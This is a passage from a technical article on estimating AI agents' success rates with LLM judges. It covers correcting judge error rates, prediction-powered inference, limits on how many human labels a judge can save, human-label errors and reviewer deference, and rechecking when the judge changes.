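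Few validation studies are large enough for this. If a team labels 20 runs per agent and half are failures, one false pass among the ten failures is compatible with a true false-pass rate of 2% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B, the team would need about 80 labelled failures from each agent. Agent A fails 43% of the time, so the team would have to label nearly 190 of its runs.

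Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much damage shared error rates can do. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Fiedler then estimated the difference using Mistral Large as the judge:

| Estimate | Gemma's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
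| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction increased the error, and its interval still excluded the true value. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

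Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before applying the same error rates to them. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the shared correction will compare the models accurately. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the data were compatible with equal J, but the shared correction still put Gemma significantly behind.

A judge can also have the same J on two agents but different error rates. If its TPR is 0.9 and its TNR is 0.6 on one agent, and the reverse on the other, J is 0.5 for both. Applying one agent's rates to the other would shift the corrected score by 60 percentage points. Fiedler therefore also asks evaluators to report both rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and to make a weaker claim when J is low instead of looking for a method that gives a better result.

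### Many judge scores and a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a score without estimating TPR and TNR. It measures the judge's average error on a small labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's score on a large unlabelled one. With invented numbers for agent B, the steps are:

1. The judge grades 1,000 runs that nobody has labelled and passes 60%.
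2. People label another 100 runs, chosen at random, and pass 44.
3. The judge grades the same 100 runs and passes 63, which is 19 points too many.
4. The team subtracts those 19 points from 60% and gets an estimate of 41%.

Starting from the human result gives the same estimate: 44 + (60 − 63) = 41. Here the judge's verdicts adjust for luck in choosing the sample. The judge passed a slightly higher share of the labelled runs than of the others, so the labelled runs were probably slightly more successful than average, and the method lowers the human figure to correct for this.

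A poor judge makes this adjustment unreliable. On agent B, the full adjustment introduces as much noise as it removes, so the estimate is no more precise than the 100 human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ:

p = human pass rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human labels. For agent B, it is close to 0.5, which gives an estimate of about 42.5%. If the verdicts were unrelated to the labels, λ would be 0 and the estimate would depend on the human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction would become unstable in that case.

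In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8 points.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample drawn at random from the agent's own runs, with the same mix of tasks as the full evaluation. If the team labels mostly hard tasks, the estimate will be wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction can tolerate a different mix of tasks in the labelled sample, as long as the judge's TPR and TNR are the same as in the full evaluation. That is also a strong condition, since a judge may well make more errors on hard tasks.

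### How many labels a judge can save

The value of a judge's verdicts depends on ρ, their correlation with the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that even with unlimited judge verdicts, a team gains at most the equivalent of multiplying its human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

For agent A, ρ² is 0.5, so 100 labels combined with the judge's scores can give an estimate as precise as 200 labels alone. For agent B, ρ² is 0.25, and the same 100 labels are equivalent to only 133. The judge is therefore less useful when it shares errors with the agent, even after the correction.

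Dorner and colleagues' main theorem states that ρ² is at most 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model it judges, meaning that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the judged model succeeds. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, and a judge passes 92% of the successful runs and rejects 70% of the failed ones. The judge is right about 90% of the time, no more often than a rule that passes every run. Even so, combining 100 human labels with the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of runs estimates the agent's success rate as precisely as about 140 human labels alone.

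The theorem also assumes that

- every score is a pass or a fail
- the team chooses the runs to label uniformly at random
- the estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average
- the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the tasks

Dorner and colleagues show that the limit still holds for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy. Sampling separately from groups of tasks can help somewhat, but in their experiments with leading models, the judge still rarely helped more than doubling the number of human labels would have.

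The judge's accuracy relative to the agent's success rate matters most. Neither agent A nor agent B meets the theorem's condition, because the judge is right about 86% of A's runs and 72% of B's, far more often than either agent succeeds. If the judge passed 95% of A's successes and rejected 95% of its failures, each human label would be worth about five labels used without the judge. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit, under which a judge whose error rate is half the agent's failure rate can multiply the value of the labels by at most four.

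In their experiments on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain from pass/fail verdicts stayed below a factor of two, often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The judges had only evidence that was also available to the model they judged. An agent's judge may have outside evidence, such as the final database, and could then save far more human labels, but the team still needs some human labels to confirm that it does.

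### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

Estimates of a judge's error rates can be far from the truth when they are based on only a few dozen human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of inaccurate estimates by assuming only that each error rate lies within a range.

Their method first uses the labelled runs to set two ranges, one for the share of failures that the judge catches and one for the share of successes that it wrongly flags. If people find ten failures in the sample and the judge caught seven, the first range is about 51% to 82%. Both ranges narrow as people label more runs. The method then finds the failure rate and judge error rates that together best explain all the data, including the runs that only the judge has graded, while keeping the judge's rates within those ranges.

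The ranges are 75% credible intervals, so each has about a one-in-four chance of missing the true rate, which would bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept this bias because the estimate varies less from sample to sample, which can make the total error smaller. Because the method is biased, the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved does not apply to it.

The measured gains are modest. The basic version reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all runs alike. A second version, which groups runs by the judge's confidence and sets a separate range for each group, reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these maximum reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

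### When the human labels are wrong

Every correction treats the human labels as the truth, so it carries their errors into the result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and people mislabel 5% of runs at random, so that they pass 86% of the runs. A judge that made no errors would appear too lenient, and the correction would lower its accurate score from 90% to 86%.

Some of a judge's apparent errors may only be differences of opinion. The agreement figures from *MM-ToolSandBox* imply that its three experts split two to one on about 16 of the 100 runs. The default judge disagreed with the majority on 14 runs. If many of those were among the 16, some of its verdicts may be defensible. Publishing each expert's labels lets readers check how many of a judge's apparent errors are on runs where the experts disagreed.

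Some reviewers can also be harsher overall than others. Gumus cites an evaluation programme in which two people scored the same batches and their averages differed by 0.79 standard deviations. If one such reviewer labels agent A's runs and the other labels agent B's, the corrected scores will show a difference between the agents that comes from the reviewers. Assigning runs from both agents to each reviewer at random avoids this.

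*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that business executives face, acknowledges that a different group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. It also notes that the organisers lose access to the original experts over time, so later models may get their labels from people with different standards.

Sometimes most of the reference labels come from a model rather than from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mainly show agreement with a model.

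The rubber-stamp effect described earlier can make human labels almost as dependent on a model. Its size is easy to calculate for 100 of agent B's runs. The agent succeeds in 40, and the judge passes 36 of those along with 24 of the 60 failures. Suppose the reviewers accept half of the judge's errors:

| | Independent reviewers | Reviewers who defer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Runs the reviewers pass | 40 | 50 |
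| Agreement with judge | 72% | 86% |
| Measured TPR | 90% | 96% |
| Measured TNR | 60% | 76% |
| Corrected success rate | 40% | 50% |

Deference makes the judge look much better and moves the corrected score halfway back to the judge's 60%. A team couldn't detect the problem from the numbers, because a good judge would also produce high agreement. Reviewers therefore need to record their own labels before they see the judge's verdict. If a team wants them to reconsider a label after seeing the judge's explanation, it should keep both versions and use the first to measure the judge's errors.

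### When the judge changes

A judge's error rates apply to a particular model, prompt and set of evidence. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing the judge model was likely to shift scores for single answers more than comparisons between two answers. Gumus cites a recent example from WellnessBench, where a new judge model moved pass rates by 9 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models tested.

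Checking a new judge usually takes little work because, as Fiedler points out, a team can run it on transcripts that people have already labelled. Rechecking a judge for a new agent takes more work, because the agent may make kinds of errors that the judge handles differently.

| What changed | What the team needs to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's model, prompt or evidence | Run the new judge on the labelled transcripts |
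| The agent's model or harness | Label a sample of the new agent's runs |
| The rubric or the shop's policy | Label the old transcripts again, then rerun the judge |

A team that revises the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the human labels can no longer use those transcripts to measure the judge's errors, so it should set some labelled runs aside for the final check. Regularly rerunning the judge on stored transcripts also helps detect unannounced changes a provider makes to a hosted model.

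*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a judge trained specifically for grading still works on answers from models newer or older than the models whose answers it was trained on. A judge can become less accurate as the agents change, even if its version is fixed, so new human labels are still needed.

A new judge can agree with people about as often as the old one and still produce a very different pass rate. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, replacing Sonnet with Qwen would raise agreement with people only from 86% to 87%, but it would raise the pass rate on the same 100 runs from 34% to 51%. Correcting each judge's pass rate with that judge's own error rates gives 44%, which matches the pass rate from human labels. If the team switched to Qwen but kept using Sonnet's error rates, the corrected pass rate would be 69%.
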